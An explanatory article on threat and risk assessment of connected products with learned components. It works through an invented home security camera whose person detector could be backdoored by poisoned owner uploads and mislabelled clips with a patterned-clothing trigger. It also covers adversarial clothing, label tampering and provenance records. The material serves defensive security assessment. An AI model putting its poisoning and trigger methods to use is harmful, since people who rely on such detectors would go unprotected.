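# Threat modelling of training-data attacks on connected products that contain machine learning

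## How product security assessments work and what training-data attacks are

A product security assessment is a structured study of how someone could attack a product, how much harm would follow, and what the maker intends to do about it. Makers of connected products (devices or software that exchange data with a network or with other devices) carry one out during design and revise it when the product changes. The resulting documents list the things worth protecting, the ways an attacker could get at them, and a rating and decision for each risk. Designers use these documents to set security requirements, and testers use them to write test cases. Where the law requires approval before sale, an authority also reads them.

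The consequences of a risk assessment are clearest for cars. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the United Nations rules on vehicle cybersecurity, an approval authority checks the maker's documented risk assessment and then tests a vehicle to see whether it has the promised protections. The authority must refuse approval if the maker did not do the assessment properly or left out threats listed in the regulation's annex. The tests concentrate on the risks that the assessment rated high, so a risk rated too low tends to be missed in both the design and the tests. After approval, the maker reports at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work.

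The usual method comes from ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). The standard's procedure for finding and rating risks is threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). The Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, says on its guidance page *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the regulation's requirements map closely onto the standard. Krzeszewski (2025), co-convener of the working group, expected in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* that development of the second edition would start in 2026 and take at least three years.

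A vehicle standard does not bind the maker of a home camera, but its steps still apply if the people in and around the house replace the standard's "road users". *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) points out that the standard specifies what each step must deliver but not how to do it, which makes it easy to adapt.

### The steps of a TARA

The work starts with a description of the item, the standard's word for a component or set of components that performs one function at the level of the whole vehicle. The description covers the item's boundary, its functions, a preliminary architecture and the assessor's assumptions. For example, the item could be a car's braking system, with a controller that accepts new firmware (the software stored in a device that runs its hardware) over the air. The maker signs each firmware file with a secret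 key. The controller holds the matching public key, uses it to check the signature and rejects any file that fails. Anyone who obtains the secret key can therefore write brake firmware that every such car will accept. UNECE lists the compromise of a software provider's keys among the threats that every car maker must consider.

*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) counts seven activities from this point on, beginning with identifying the assets. The standard defines an asset as an object that has value or contributes to value. Each asset has properties worth protecting, usually confidentiality, integrity and availability. For example, the signing key needs confidentiality, while the firmware needs integrity, meaning that nobody has altered it without authority.

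The assessor uses the assets to work out damage scenarios, which are harmful consequences for people. Abouelnaga and Jakobs give the example of a high-speed collision after a car brakes fully without a command. A damage scenario does not mention an attacker. The threat scenario gives the cause by stating which property of which asset fails and to what effect. In this example, the threat scenario might be that the brake firmware loses its integrity because altered firmware carries a valid signature, and the car brakes by itself. Assessors find threat scenarios in workshops or with checklists such as STRIDE, a Microsoft scheme that sorts threats into six types, including spoofing, tampering and denial of service.

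The assessor then rates the safety, financial, operational and privacy impact of each damage scenario on four levels, from negligible to severe. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the standard's worked example, a headlamp system. A headlamp that goes out at night and causes the car to hit a tree is rated severe for safety, while a headlamp stuck on low beam is rated moderate, and only in the operational category. The unwanted braking would surely be rated severe.

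An attack path is the sequence of deliberate actions that brings a threat scenario about. The assessor can work downwards from the threat scenario, asking what would have to happen first, or upwards from known weaknesses. For the brake firmware at least three paths suggest themselves:

- an employee with access to the signing server copies the key;
- an intruder reaches the same server from the internet and takes the key;
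- someone slips altered code into the firmware before the maker signs it.

The last path doesn't require a stolen key. UNECE lists it separately, as manipulation of the software before an intact update process. It is the conventional attack most similar to an attack on training data.

The assessor then rates the feasibility of each path, from very low to high, according to the effort an attacker would need. One common scheme adds up points for time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment. ISO/SAE define attack feasibility as the ease of carrying out the path successfully, so an easy attack rates high even if nobody is likely to try it. Suppose the assessor rates the dishonest employee's path medium and the other two low. ISO/SAE suggest taking the highest rating when several paths lead to one threat scenario, so this scenario is rated medium.

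The risk value combines impact and feasibility into a whole number from 1 to 5. In the standard's example matrix, severe impact with medium feasibility gives 4. If the easiest attack path had very low feasibility, the same collision would score 2. These values are less firm than they look. When Marques and colleagues rated the headlamp's spoofing attack using a public catalogue of attack patterns, they got 3, while the standard's example gives 4.

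The last step is treatment, for which the standard lists four options. The maker can avoid the risk, here by giving up remote updates, though it would then lose the quickest way of repairing faults. It can reduce the risk, for instance by keeping the key in a tamper-resistant module that signs files without releasing the key, and by having two employees approve each signature. It can share the risk, say with a supplier or an insurer. Or it can retain the risk and write down why. A maker that shares a risk, or retains one based on assumptions, records the reasoning as a cybersecurity claim, which someone may then have to monitor. All of this goes into the cybersecurity case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risks are "not unreasonable".

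This kind of assessment assumes that software doesn't change between controlled updates, so a rating for one release holds until the next. It also assumes that an input can be trusted once the system has authenticated its source.

### How a trained model gets into a product

A learned component is a part of a product whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Its core is a model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. A model that detects people takes an image and outputs a list of boxes, each with a score for how strongly the model assigns it to the class "person".

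Training begins with examples. Each pairs an image with a label, in this case the boxes that somebody has drawn around the people in it. A program runs the model on an example and computes the loss, a number that grows with the gap between the model's output and the label. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and it goes through the whole training set in this way many times over. In symbols, with n examples x₁ to xₙ and their labels y₁ to yₙ, the program looks for the weights θ that make

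(1/n) × Σᵢ L( f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ )

as small as possible, where f_θ is the model with those weights and L is the loss. Nothing in the sum depends on who supplied an example or why.

A product maker can take a pre-trained model, a network that someone else has already trained on a large general collection of data, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on the maker's own data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that organisations increasingly do this. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, a draft European standard of May 2026 on the cybersecurity of AI systems, counts fine-tuning data as training data. An assessor should do the same, because fine-tuning data shapes the shipped model's weights as directly as the original training data does.

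Engineers then test the model on examples held back from training. If the results are good enough, the maker packs the weights into an update, signs it and sends it out. The device checks the signature, loads the weights and runs the model on its own images. The weights on the device typically do not change until the next update arrives. Meanwhile, the maker gathers new examples, often from the devices, and repeats the process.

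The training pipeline is the people, systems and steps that collect, label, store and use the data. Most of it runs on servers rather than on the product. For vehicles, the ISO/SAE standard excludes back-end servers, and Krzeszewski reports that the second edition will not cover external systems either. But UNECE requires the maker to consider interactions with external systems, and its annex lists threats to back-end servers first. An assessor who reads only the ISO/SAE standard could overlook the pipeline that produces the model's behaviour.

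### Attacks on training

NIST classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they happen. At the training stage, an attacker may control some of the data, the labels, the weights or the training code. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or changes training examples so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. Some of the n terms in the sum above then come from the attacker's examples, and the training program works to lower them along with the others. If the maker accepts examples from outside, the attacker can do this without breaking into any system.

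The crudest aim is to make the model worse in general, which NIST calls availability poisoning. In an early example, researchers wrote spam full of words that also appear in legitimate mail, and a filter trained on these messages began to reject legitimate mail too. This kind of damage usually lowers the model's measured accuracy, so a manufacturer that tests every release has a fair chance of catching it, though rather late. NIST also counts a subtler attack on intrusion detectors in industrial plants as availability poisoning. Engineers often retrain these detectors on operating data because sensor readings drift over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can get the detector to treat them as normal, so that the real attack later raises no alarm.

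Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on a few inputs that the attacker has chosen, but not on other inputs. This is easy for an attacker who controls the labels, since a handful of mislabelled examples may be enough. Researchers have therefore put more work into clean-label poisoning, in which someone else assigns the labels and the attacker can alter only the examples. A related attack targets a whole group of inputs that share some feature. NIST considers targeted poisoning hard to defend against, and there is an impossibility result for defending against attacks on whole groups.

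A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The first published backdoor attack, from 2017, targeted image classifiers. The attackers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they had chosen. The trained model classified ordinary images correctly but assigned any image with the patch to the attackers' chosen class. Later work replaced the digital patch with physical objects such as sunglasses and earrings. The attacker has to influence the training data and then present the trigger to the trained model. According to NIST, no other attack in the literature requires control of both the training data and the model's input.

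An attacker can also make an object detector miss an object entirely. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) calls this an object disappearance attack and cites earlier experiments in which a particular T-shirt hid its wearer from the detector. According to *CIS-BA* (2025), those experiments were the first to use a physical trigger against object detectors.

How well such attacks work depends a good deal on what the attacker controls. Dunnett and colleagues tested several on three detectors, using COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Their own method made the detectors miss about 97 to 98 per cent of the objects with a trigger, but it adds a penalty term to the loss, so the attacker must control the training process. Attacks that altered only the data hid 29 to 62 per cent of the objects from two of the detectors and 32 to 98 per cent from the third, DINO.

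Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoned data alone is unreliable for planting backdoors in detectors. Their figures support this, though an unreliable attack can still do harm. In the DINO results, the two data-only attacks that hid nearly everything also cut the detector's ordinary accuracy score from 50.4 to about 42 and 38, a drop that a maker's routine tests should reveal. However, these attacks tried to hide every kind of object, and the experiment does not show whether hiding only people would be easier.

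Model poisoning means tampering with the model instead of the data. An attacker may alter its weights, the updates sent for training, or a pre-trained component that the maker downloads. The boundary between data poisoning and model poisoning varies slightly between documents. CEN-CENELEC, for instance, counts manipulating data that a system looks up while running as data poisoning, although this does not involve training. The pre-trained component is perhaps the most worrying case for a product maker, because the tampering may have happened before the project began.

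Model poisoning is also the typical attack on federated learning, a way of training in which devices compute model updates locally and a server combines them. The raw data stays on the devices, but the server receives weight updates from machines it does not control, so an attacker who controls some of them can send any update they like. NIST reports that an attacker usually needs to control a large share of the devices to degrade the shared model. Most backdoors planted this way fade unless the compromised devices take part in training regularly.

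### Attacks on a finished model

An attacker who cannot reach the training pipeline can still make the model produce wrong outputs by manipulating its inputs. This is called an evasion attack, and the manipulated inputs are called adversarial examples. The attacker leaves the model unchanged and searches for an input on which it fails.

Wang, Long and colleagues did this with clothes in *AdvTiles* (2026). They composed a camouflage pattern from small tiles, rendered it on a three-dimensional human figure, and placed the figure in street scenes under varying weather and light. They then ran a person detector on the scenes and adjusted the tiles to lower its confidence that a person was there. This resembles training, except that the pattern changes while the detector's weights stay fixed. In simulated scenes the pattern defeated the detectors 86.2 per cent of the time on average. Wang and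 colleagues also had the clothes made and tested them at various distances and angles.

Adversarial clothing looks the same from the outside as a backdoor triggered by a T-shirt, because in both cases someone walks past wearing an odd pattern and the detector misses them. The causes and remedies are quite different, though. Adversarial clothing requires the attacker to compute a pattern that works on the detector, whereas a backdoor attacker picks the pattern first, perhaps from a shop, and poisons the model to respond to it. There is no particular reason to expect the backdoor pattern to work on a detector trained without the poisoned examples. Stricter checks on the training data would do nothing against Wang and colleagues' clothes. An assessor has to list both attacks, since they lead to the same damage and protecting against one leaves the product vulnerable to the other.

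Evasion is also much more common in practice than poisoning. NIST mentions more than 80,000 attempts to fool one American identity-checking service in the second half of 2020, many of them using just masks or pictures of other people. There are few documented cases of poisoning, which NIST attributes to the difficulty of gaining control over someone else's training. In 2016 users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that updated itself from its conversations, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of messages to mislead Gmail's spam classifier. Someone also submitted many near-copies of a piece of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files, which caused it to misclassify that family of ransomware. In all three cases, the attackers relied on the system continuing to update itself on outside material.

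### The example camera

A home security camera that detects people can have the same weakness. The camera described below and all its numbers are invented, with round figures to keep the arithmetic simple.

The maker has sold 200,000 cameras. Each one runs a model that alerts the owner when it detects a person. Fifty thousand owners have agreed to share clips with the maker. They can also correct the labels, for instance by marking that a "person" was a coat on a washing line. The model starts from a public pre-trained network. Every month the maker retrains it on 1,000,000 clips, of which 200,000 come from owners. The maker does not limit how many clips one account can contribute. After each retraining, the maker signs an update and sends it to every camera.

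Owners thus supply a fifth of the training set, and the average owner who shares clips uploads four a month. Without an upload limit, a single account could upload 1,000 clips in a month, which is 0.1 per cent of the whole training set, and one person may hold several accounts.

The attacker wants a person wearing a certain pattern to go undetected. This is a backdoor with the pattern as its trigger, and the obvious way to plant it is data poisoning. The attacker buys a camera, opens an account, films people wearing the pattern, relabels the clips as showing nobody, and waits for the monthly retraining. If enough of the clips reach the training data and the model learns the backdoor, a person wearing the pattern can walk up to any house with one of these cameras without setting off an alert.

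The damage scenario, a burglary that the camera should have reported, is ordinary for a security product, but the attack path is less so. The attacker has a valid account and uses it as the maker intended, except for supplying false labels. The attacker doesn't need the signing key, and every camera's signature check succeeds because the maker produced and signed the update. The update goes to all 200,000 cameras, including those of owners who have never shared a clip.

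## Setting the boundary and listing the assets

An assessor has to set a boundary before listing the assets, and the obvious boundary is the device itself. For the example camera, this includes the image sensor, the processor, the firmware, the owner's Wi-Fi password, any stored clips and the weights of the person detector. An assessor using this boundary would ask whether somebody could alter the weights, note that the camera rejects any update without the maker's signature, and give the attack path a low rating.

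The rating would be right for that path but would not apply to the backdoor. The maker's own training program writes the backdoor into the weights, using servers and a dataset that the drawing leaves out. The drawing also omits the labels, the contractor who produces most of them, and the test used to decide whether a model is good enough to ship. Every later step of a TARA works from the asset list, so nobody will write a threat scenario for any of these omitted items.

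The assessor can set a useful boundary by starting from the weights on the device and working backwards. The assessor asks which program wrote the weights, which files that program read and who could have changed those files, then repeats the questions for each file. This brings in the training servers and the labelling contractor but leaves out the maker's payroll system. The trail often ends at a supplier that will not show its records, so the assessor has to write down an assumption instead.

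### What the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The law is only partly helpful in setting the boundary. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to most connected hardware and software sold in the EU, and its main obligations start on 11 December 2027. Article 13 requires the maker to assess the product's cybersecurity risks and use the results in planning, design, development, production, delivery and maintenance. The assessment must at least analyse risks from the intended purpose, the foreseeable use and the conditions of use, such as the operating environment or the assets to be protected. It must also take into account how long people are expected to use the product. The maker must keep the assessment up to date during the support period, normally five years or more, and include it in the technical documentation.

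Article 13 of the Cyber Resilience Act does not list assets or prescribe a rating method, so a maker can use a TARA. However, the Act defines risk as a combination of the size of a loss and the likelihood of an incident, while the feasibility rating in a TARA leaves likelihood out. The Act also gives the maker less room to retain a risk. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the guidance that the European Commission adopted on 27 July 2026, the maker has to reach an appropriate level of security for the product, and its own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs do not determine that level.

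The Act covers the training servers if they count as "remote data processing", which the European Union treats as part of the product. Processing counts if it happens at a distance, the maker developed the software or is responsible for it, and the product could not perform one of its functions without the processing. According to *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), an article by the security consultancy Schutzwerk, any function counts, not just the main one. The maker's software can also qualify when it runs on rented servers. Generic storage from another company normally does not qualify, but the maker still has to assess it as a dependency.

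If the camera sends its alerts through the maker's servers, that service meets all three conditions, because without it the owner gets no alert. The monthly retraining probably fails the third, because if the maker switched off its training servers, every camera would go on detecting people with the weights it already has. The Commission seems to have rejected the argument that training counts because the detector couldn't exist without it, which would also bring in every tool the maker uses to build its software. Orrick reports that a maker's internal systems, including the automated pipelines that build and release software, are not remote data processing, and a training pipeline seems most similar to those.

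This is an inference, since neither Orrick nor Schutzwerk discusses model training, and they disagree on a related case. Orrick excludes the infrastructure for distributing security updates, whereas Schutzwerk counts an update service run by the maker as part of the product. The guidance is also not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's unofficial guide, *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The guide also reports that, as of 27 July 2026, the EU had not yet cited any harmonised standard for the Act in its Official Journal, so makers had no standard that would create a legal presumption of compliance.

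Parts of the pipeline may fall within the definition even if retraining does not. The camera's app lets users share clips and correct labels, and both functions need the maker's servers, so the service that receives the clips is probably remote data processing. The legal boundary would then fall between intake and training. Retraining could also fall within the definition for a different product. If a camera learned to recognise its owner's dog, and the maker's servers did the learning, the camera could not perform that function without them.

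Servers that fall outside the definition of remote data processing can still matter to the risk assessment, because Article 13 covers development and production, and the maker produces the detector by training it. The technical documentation must also describe the production process and how the maker validated it. The safest course is therefore to include the whole pipeline in the assessment and record separately which parts the maker regards as remote data processing and why.

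The Act's general requirement of an appropriate level of cybersecurity, based on the risks, is a better basis for dealing with data poisoning than its more specific requirements. One of the specific requirements protects the integrity of data against changes "not authorised by the user", but in the camera example the attacker is a user and authorises every change to their own clips.

Under recital 51, in the explanatory preamble of the Cyber Resilience Act, the risk assessment for a product that is also a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act should consider attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter the system's behaviour, including by data poisoning. The person with the camera account is authorised to upload clips but not to change what 200,000 cameras detect, so "unauthorised" ought to cover them. Under Article 12, a high-risk product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential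 requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, if its declaration of conformity demonstrates the required level of protection. The AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements still apply separately.

The example camera is probably not a high-risk system, because it detects a person's presence without identifying anyone. Its maker therefore cannot rely on recital 51 as a reminder to consider data poisoning and has to identify that threat through the ordinary risk assessment. But home security cameras are on the Cyber Resilience Act's list of important products, which face stricter conformity checks. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties, and the timetable has been under revision since then, so the maker of a high-risk product should take the date from the current consolidated text.

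Cars and medical devices fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act because they have their own rules. For cars, these include UN Regulation No. 155. Medical devices come under two EU regulations of 2017 that require risk management and IT security measures, and they have had specific cybersecurity guidance since December 2019. The Cyber Resilience Act does cover a fitness band that monitors health but isn't legally a medical device, as well as most industrial controllers.

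### Intel's asset-centric method

Once the pipeline is inside the boundary, the assessor needs a way of finding everything in it. At Intel, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, proposed a method that starts from the assets instead of from known attacks. They sort the assets of an AI system into eight types:

- inputs, which are the data the finished model processes, such as the camera's images;
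- outputs, such as the boxes around people;
- output details, such as the score attached to each box;
- datasets, including raw data, labels and records of origin and time;
- model parameters, mainly the weights and the changes made to them in training;
- hyperparameters, which are settings that engineers choose, such as the number of layers in the network or the rules for filtering data;
- validation or monitoring criteria, such as the accuracy a model must reach before release;
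- validation or monitoring results.

The last two are easy to forget. Even in the paper, the examples of validation criteria repeat the list for inputs, apparently by mistake, and the real examples (performance thresholds and rules for stopping training) appear only later. The results should be kept confidential as well as protected from tampering, because a report of where a model fails would help an attacker.

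In a conventional assessment, an asset usually either keeps its integrity or loses it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues distinguish four degrees of compromise. An attacker who can make arbitrary changes can rewrite any part of the asset, as an administrator of the camera maker's data store could do with the training set. An attacker who can make limited changes can alter only part of the asset or has to stay within some constraint. A worker at the labelling contractor, for instance, can alter labels on the clips assigned to them but has to avoid errors that a spot check would catch. An attacker with influence can affect the asset only through something related to it, for example by falsifying test results, which could lead engineers to choose different training settings. An attacker who can contribute can add data but cannot read what is already there, like a camera owner uploading a clip.

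The method also divides loss of confidentiality into four degrees and leaves availability undivided, for a total of nine capabilities. For training data, the ability to contribute is probably the most valuable addition. A customer uploading a clip through the app is not a breach in ordinary security terms, so an assessor who looks only for unauthorised changes will not record it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call this capability "uniquely prevalent, and devastating, for AI".

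An attacker who controls part of an asset usually has weaker control over the whole. In one example, a dataset combines a source that the attacker controls with a trusted source that the attacker cannot see. Someone inspects the attacker's data during labelling, so the attacker can make only limited changes to it, and can only contribute to the combined dataset. Control also weakens from one asset to another that depends on it. An attacker who can make arbitrary changes to a training set can only influence the model, because the training program determines the weights.

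These rules give a short chain for the camera. If nobody reviews the uploads, the attacker can make arbitrary changes to their own clips and labels. They can contribute to the training set as a whole, which gives them influence over the weights. That in turn gives them influence over the camera's output, but only for images that contain the pattern. The attacker has much less control at the end of the chain than at the start, but the harm is much greater because the weights go to every camera. An assessor who took "influence" to mean "minor" would therefore badly underrate the threat.

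The assessor lists the assets at each stage of the system's life (collecting data, training, deployment). For each asset, they identify the weaknesses and what capability each one would give to different kinds of attacker. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call the combined result the adversary's footprint. Knowing what access each stage needs helps the assessor find unnecessary permissions. For example, training normally has to read the dataset but never has to alter the stored copy, so a training program with permission to write to it has a fault that is easy to fix.

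Separately, an analyst lists the minimum capabilities each known attack requires. A backdoor attack requires the ability to contribute to the training set and to make limited changes to the model's inputs. The attack is in scope if the footprint contains both. The camera's footprint does, because the app lets owners contribute clips and anyone can change the input by walking past in a patterned coat. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues have built a program that does this matching.

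#### Suppliers that cannot be inspected

The camera maker cannot see how the publisher of its pre-trained network collected data or protected its servers. In the Intel method, the assessor writes down which capabilities an attacker might have gained at the supplier and justifies any limit on them. Treating the network as fully under an attacker's control would put almost every attack in scope, and the assessment would no longer be useful. The justification for a limit can come from provenance records, the supplier's reputation or the asset itself, for instance if many people have used and studied it. The assessor describes each assumption in the same terms as the rest of the footprint, so it goes into the matching like any weakness found directly.

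An entry for the camera might state that an outsider could have contributed to the network's original training images but could not have changed the weights afterwards, because a well-known laboratory published the network and its hash matches the published one. (A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file that almost certainly changes if the file is altered.) If the maker leaves a risk untreated on this basis, the entry is the kind of statement that ISO/SAE call a cybersecurity claim.

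A laboratory's good reputation is reasonable evidence that it guards its servers, but poor evidence about images it collected from the public internet, since it may not know who made them. Wide use is even weaker evidence against a backdoor, because satisfied users have mostly tested ordinary behaviour.

#### Comparison with working from known attacks

The more common approach starts from a list of attacks. ATLAS, a public catalogue from the American organisation MITRE, describes the steps that attackers take against AI systems. The assessor picks an attack and checks whether a weakness in the product would allow each step. This requires a view of every part of the pipeline, and the assessor has to repeat much of the work for the next attack. With the asset-centric method, the assessor analyses the product once and compares each new attack with the existing footprint.

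The work also becomes easier to divide. In an example from Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, a hardware specialist reports that a certain fault would let an attacker briefly overwrite weights while a model is running. The specialist doesn't have to know what an evasion attack is, because the matching links the fault to the attack. The labelling contractor's security manager likewise wouldn't need to know anything about backdoors to tell the camera maker who can alter which labels.

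The method still needs a list of attacks, because the matching can find only those that someone with knowledge of machine learning has already broken down into capabilities. It also doesn't account for quantity. An account that uploads four clips and one that uploads 1,000 both "contribute", although only the second may be able to plant a backdoor. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tried the method on a company system that answers questions from internal documents, which differs considerably from a device with a sensor. They see the attack catalogues as complementing their own approach. For a product maker, it seems sensible to build the asset list first and then go through a catalogue to see what the list has missed.

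### Records of where data and models came from

An inventory goes out of date quickly unless somebody maintains it along with records of where each item came from. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from ETSI, a European standards body, contains requirements for both the inventory and the records. In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

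Developers, operators and data custodians (who control data permissions and integrity) shall keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets, including how the assets depend on one another. They shall also have ways to track, authenticate, secure and version-control the assets. The camera maker would probably hold all three roles. A conventional inventory is most likely to lack the dependencies. A list that contains "training set" and "detector" as two unconnected lines does not show that whoever can change one can affect the other.

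For training data from public sources, developers shall document how they obtained it, where it came from and how the model uses it. ETSI explain that this data may already be poisoned and that any poisoning will probably be discovered only after training, if at all. The records should contain at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. If someone later reports that a website served poisoned images during a certain week, the maker can check whether it collected anything from that site that week.

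Clips from owners are the camera's most exposed data, but the provisions for documenting their source are weaker. The requirement for public data doesn't apply because the clips don't come from a public source. Instead, they fall under a recommendation that the documentation should include the sources of training data, including fine-tuning data and human feedback. A maker could follow every "shall" about public data and still be unable to trace a clip to the account that sent it. A separate requirement covers an audit trail of how developers manage datasets, and a careful maker would read it as including the account, the camera and the upload time.

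#### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a formal list of the components in a product's software and their supply-chain relationships. The European Union requires makers to draw one up in a machine-readable format, covering at least the top-level dependencies. For the camera, it would list the operating system, the video software and the library that runs the detector. It need not list the million training clips because they are not components of the camera, though they largely determine how it behaves.

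A machine-learning bill of materials extends the list to models and data. CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used formats for software bills of materials, both have fields for this. A model's entry can give its name, version, supplier, hash, network type, training datasets, test results and intended use, and the model it was derived from. A dataset's entry can give its source, size, licence and collection method.

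Such a record is useful after an incident. If the publisher of the pre-trained network announces that an intruder replaced the file for two weeks in March, the camera maker can compare hashes and find every release built on the bad file. Without the record, engineers would have to reconstruct the history from old servers and memory.

However, the record does not show whether a dataset's contents are trustworthy. Suppose the attacker's 1,000 clips, with their false labels, are among the 200,000 that owners upload in November. The entry for that month still gives the correct source, date and number of clips. The hash also matches, because the maker computed it after the clips arrived. It would reveal a change made to the dataset in December, but not poison that was there from the start.

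The record's level of detail also limits what the maker can do with it. A single hash for the month's 200,000 clips can show that something changed later, but not which clip. If the maker keeps a hash and an account number for each clip, it can at least remove every clip from an account it comes to suspect. The entry for an outside component depends on what the supplier knew and chose to write down. A supplier that trained on images from the internet may only be able to provide a list of websites.

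### The camera's inventory

In this invented example, the 800,000 clips that do not come from owners belong to a standing collection that the maker filmed or bought. A labelling contractor draws the boxes on them. Clips from owners keep the camera's labels unless the owner corrects them. The maker validates each new model on a separate set of 20,000 clips, which the same contractor labelled. Half of these clips show a person, and the maker releases the model if it detects people in at least 95 per cent of that half.

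The table below gives the degree of control from the Intel method after each party that can write to an asset.

| Asset | Owner | Who can write to it | What depends on it | Evidence of origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pre-trained network | Outside publisher | Publisher (arbitrary change); suppliers of its original data (influence, assumed) | Starting weights of every monthly model | Download address, date and hash; nothing about the original images |
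| Clips from owners, 200,000 a month | Camera owners, who permit the maker to use them | Any of 50,000 accounts (contribute); data engineers (arbitrary change) | Training set | Account, camera serial number, upload time |
| Owners' label corrections | Maker | The same accounts, each for its own clips (contribute); data engineers (arbitrary change) | Training labels | Account and time; no evidence that the correction is true |
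| Standing collection, 800,000 clips | Maker | Film crews and sellers (contribute); data engineers (arbitrary change) | Training set | Filming records and invoices |
| Labels on the standing collection | Maker | Contractor's staff (limited change); data engineers (arbitrary change) | Training labels | Batch number and worker number, if the contractor supplies them |
| Labelling instructions | Product team | Product team (arbitrary change) | All the contractor's labels | Document history |
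| Training code, data filters and training settings | Machine-learning team | The team (arbitrary change); authors of outside software libraries (limited change, assumed) | Weights | Version history |
| Validation clips and their labels | Maker | Contractor's staff (limited change); data engineers (arbitrary change) | Validation results | Filming records, batch and worker numbers |
| Acceptance threshold, 95 per cent | Product manager | Anyone who can edit the release settings (arbitrary change) | Decision to release | Version history, if the settings have one |
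| Validation results | Machine-learning team | Test program and server administrators (arbitrary change) | Decision to release; next month's training settings | Test log |
| Finished weights before signing | Maker | Training program and server administrators (arbitrary change) | Person detection on 200,000 cameras | Hash and number of the training run |
| Signing key | Security team | Nobody after its creation; two employees together can use it | Every camera's check on updates | Record of the key's creation |
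| Records of origin | Data engineers | Data engineers (arbitrary change) | Any later search for poisoned data | Separate backup, if there is one |

If the boundary had been drawn around the device, the table would have listed only the finished weights and perhaps the signing key. Most of the other rows, such as the labelling instructions, are things that a camera maker's security team may never have considered its responsibility. If somebody adds the sentence "ignore people who are partly covered by patterned fabric" to those instructions, honest workers who follow them correctly will produce thousands of false labels.

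Some groups appear more than once in the third column. The contractor's staff can change both the training labels and the validation labels. A dishonest worker could train the detector to miss people in a certain pattern by leaving out the boxes around them, then leave the same boxes out of the validation set so that testing wouldn't reveal the error. To reduce this risk, the maker could use a second contractor for the validation labels. The data engineers are in an even stronger position, since they can alter the clips, the labels and the records that would show who made the changes.

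The validation set needs the same scrutiny as the training set, particularly in how the maker chooses its clips. If the maker had no separate set and instead held back one in fifty of all incoming clips, about 20 of the attacker's 1,000 uploads would end up in the validation set, each labelled as showing nobody. A sound detector would find a person in those clips and be scored as wrong, so the test would slightly favour a backdoored detector, whose output would match the labels.

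The threshold belongs in the inventory because it sets how many misses the maker will accept. At 95 per cent, a model may miss 500 of the 10,000 validation clips that show a person and still pass. Suppose a detector without a backdoor misses 300. If 50 of the clips happened to show the attacker's pattern and a backdoor hid the people in all of them, the detector would miss at most 350, and the maker would still release it. Somebody who lowered the threshold to 90 per cent, by changing one number in a settings file, would double the permitted misses to 1,000.

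## Finding where untrusted data enters training

The camera's inventory shows who can write to each asset. The assessor next has to follow the data into training and find out what the maker checks, and what it only assumes, each time the data passes from one party to another. Most connected products already have checks at these points, but their designers meant them to block unauthorised senders and altered files. Poisoned data often comes from an authorised sender and isn't altered on the way.

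### What a valid signature proves

Suppose the camera maker gives each camera its own secret key and certificate, and the camera signs every clip as it records it and sends it over an encrypted connection. Owners have to log in with a password and a code from their phone before correcting a label. The attacker, as an owner, can still film a friend in the patterned coat and mark the clip as showing nobody.

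| Check | What it establishes | Result for the attacker's clip |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the clip | This camera recorded the file and nobody has altered it since | Passes |
| Encrypted connection | Nobody read or changed the clip on the way | Passes |
| Device certificate | The maker built this camera | Passes |
| Owner's login | The person correcting the label controls the account | Passes |
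| Format check | The file is a playable video and the label is a permitted value | Passes, because "nobody" is a permitted value |

All five results are correct, but none of them indicates whether there was a person in the picture. The maker could also have the owner's phone sign the label. That signature would be strong proof of which account supplied a false label, which is useful once somebody suspects the label, but it would not keep the label out of training.

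Publishers of news photographs have run into the same limit with C2PA, an open standard for attaching signed records of origin to media files. According to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), a valid C2PA signature certifies that the record was signed with a particular key and hasn't changed since, but not that its statements are true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) finds only two security claims in the specifications, which are that software can detect tampering with the record and changes to certain parts of the file. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) adds that the depicted event and the caption still need independent corroboration. Training labels, like captions, need this corroboration even when their records are signed.

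A maker that trusts an authenticated clip assumes that nobody staged the scene, that the sensor recorded it accurately and that the label is correct. The assessor should write down these assumptions for each route by which data reaches training.

### The entry routes

#### The physical scene

Conventional protections such as tamper switches and locked brackets secure the camera but not the scene in front of the lens, which an attacker can manipulate without an account. Suppose the attacker hangs a patterned coat on a fence opposite the house of a neighbour who shares clips with the camera's maker. The camera reports a person, and the neighbour correctly changes the label to "nobody". The maker receives a genuine clip with a true label from an honest customer, and training on it pushes the model towards treating the pattern as part of an empty scene.

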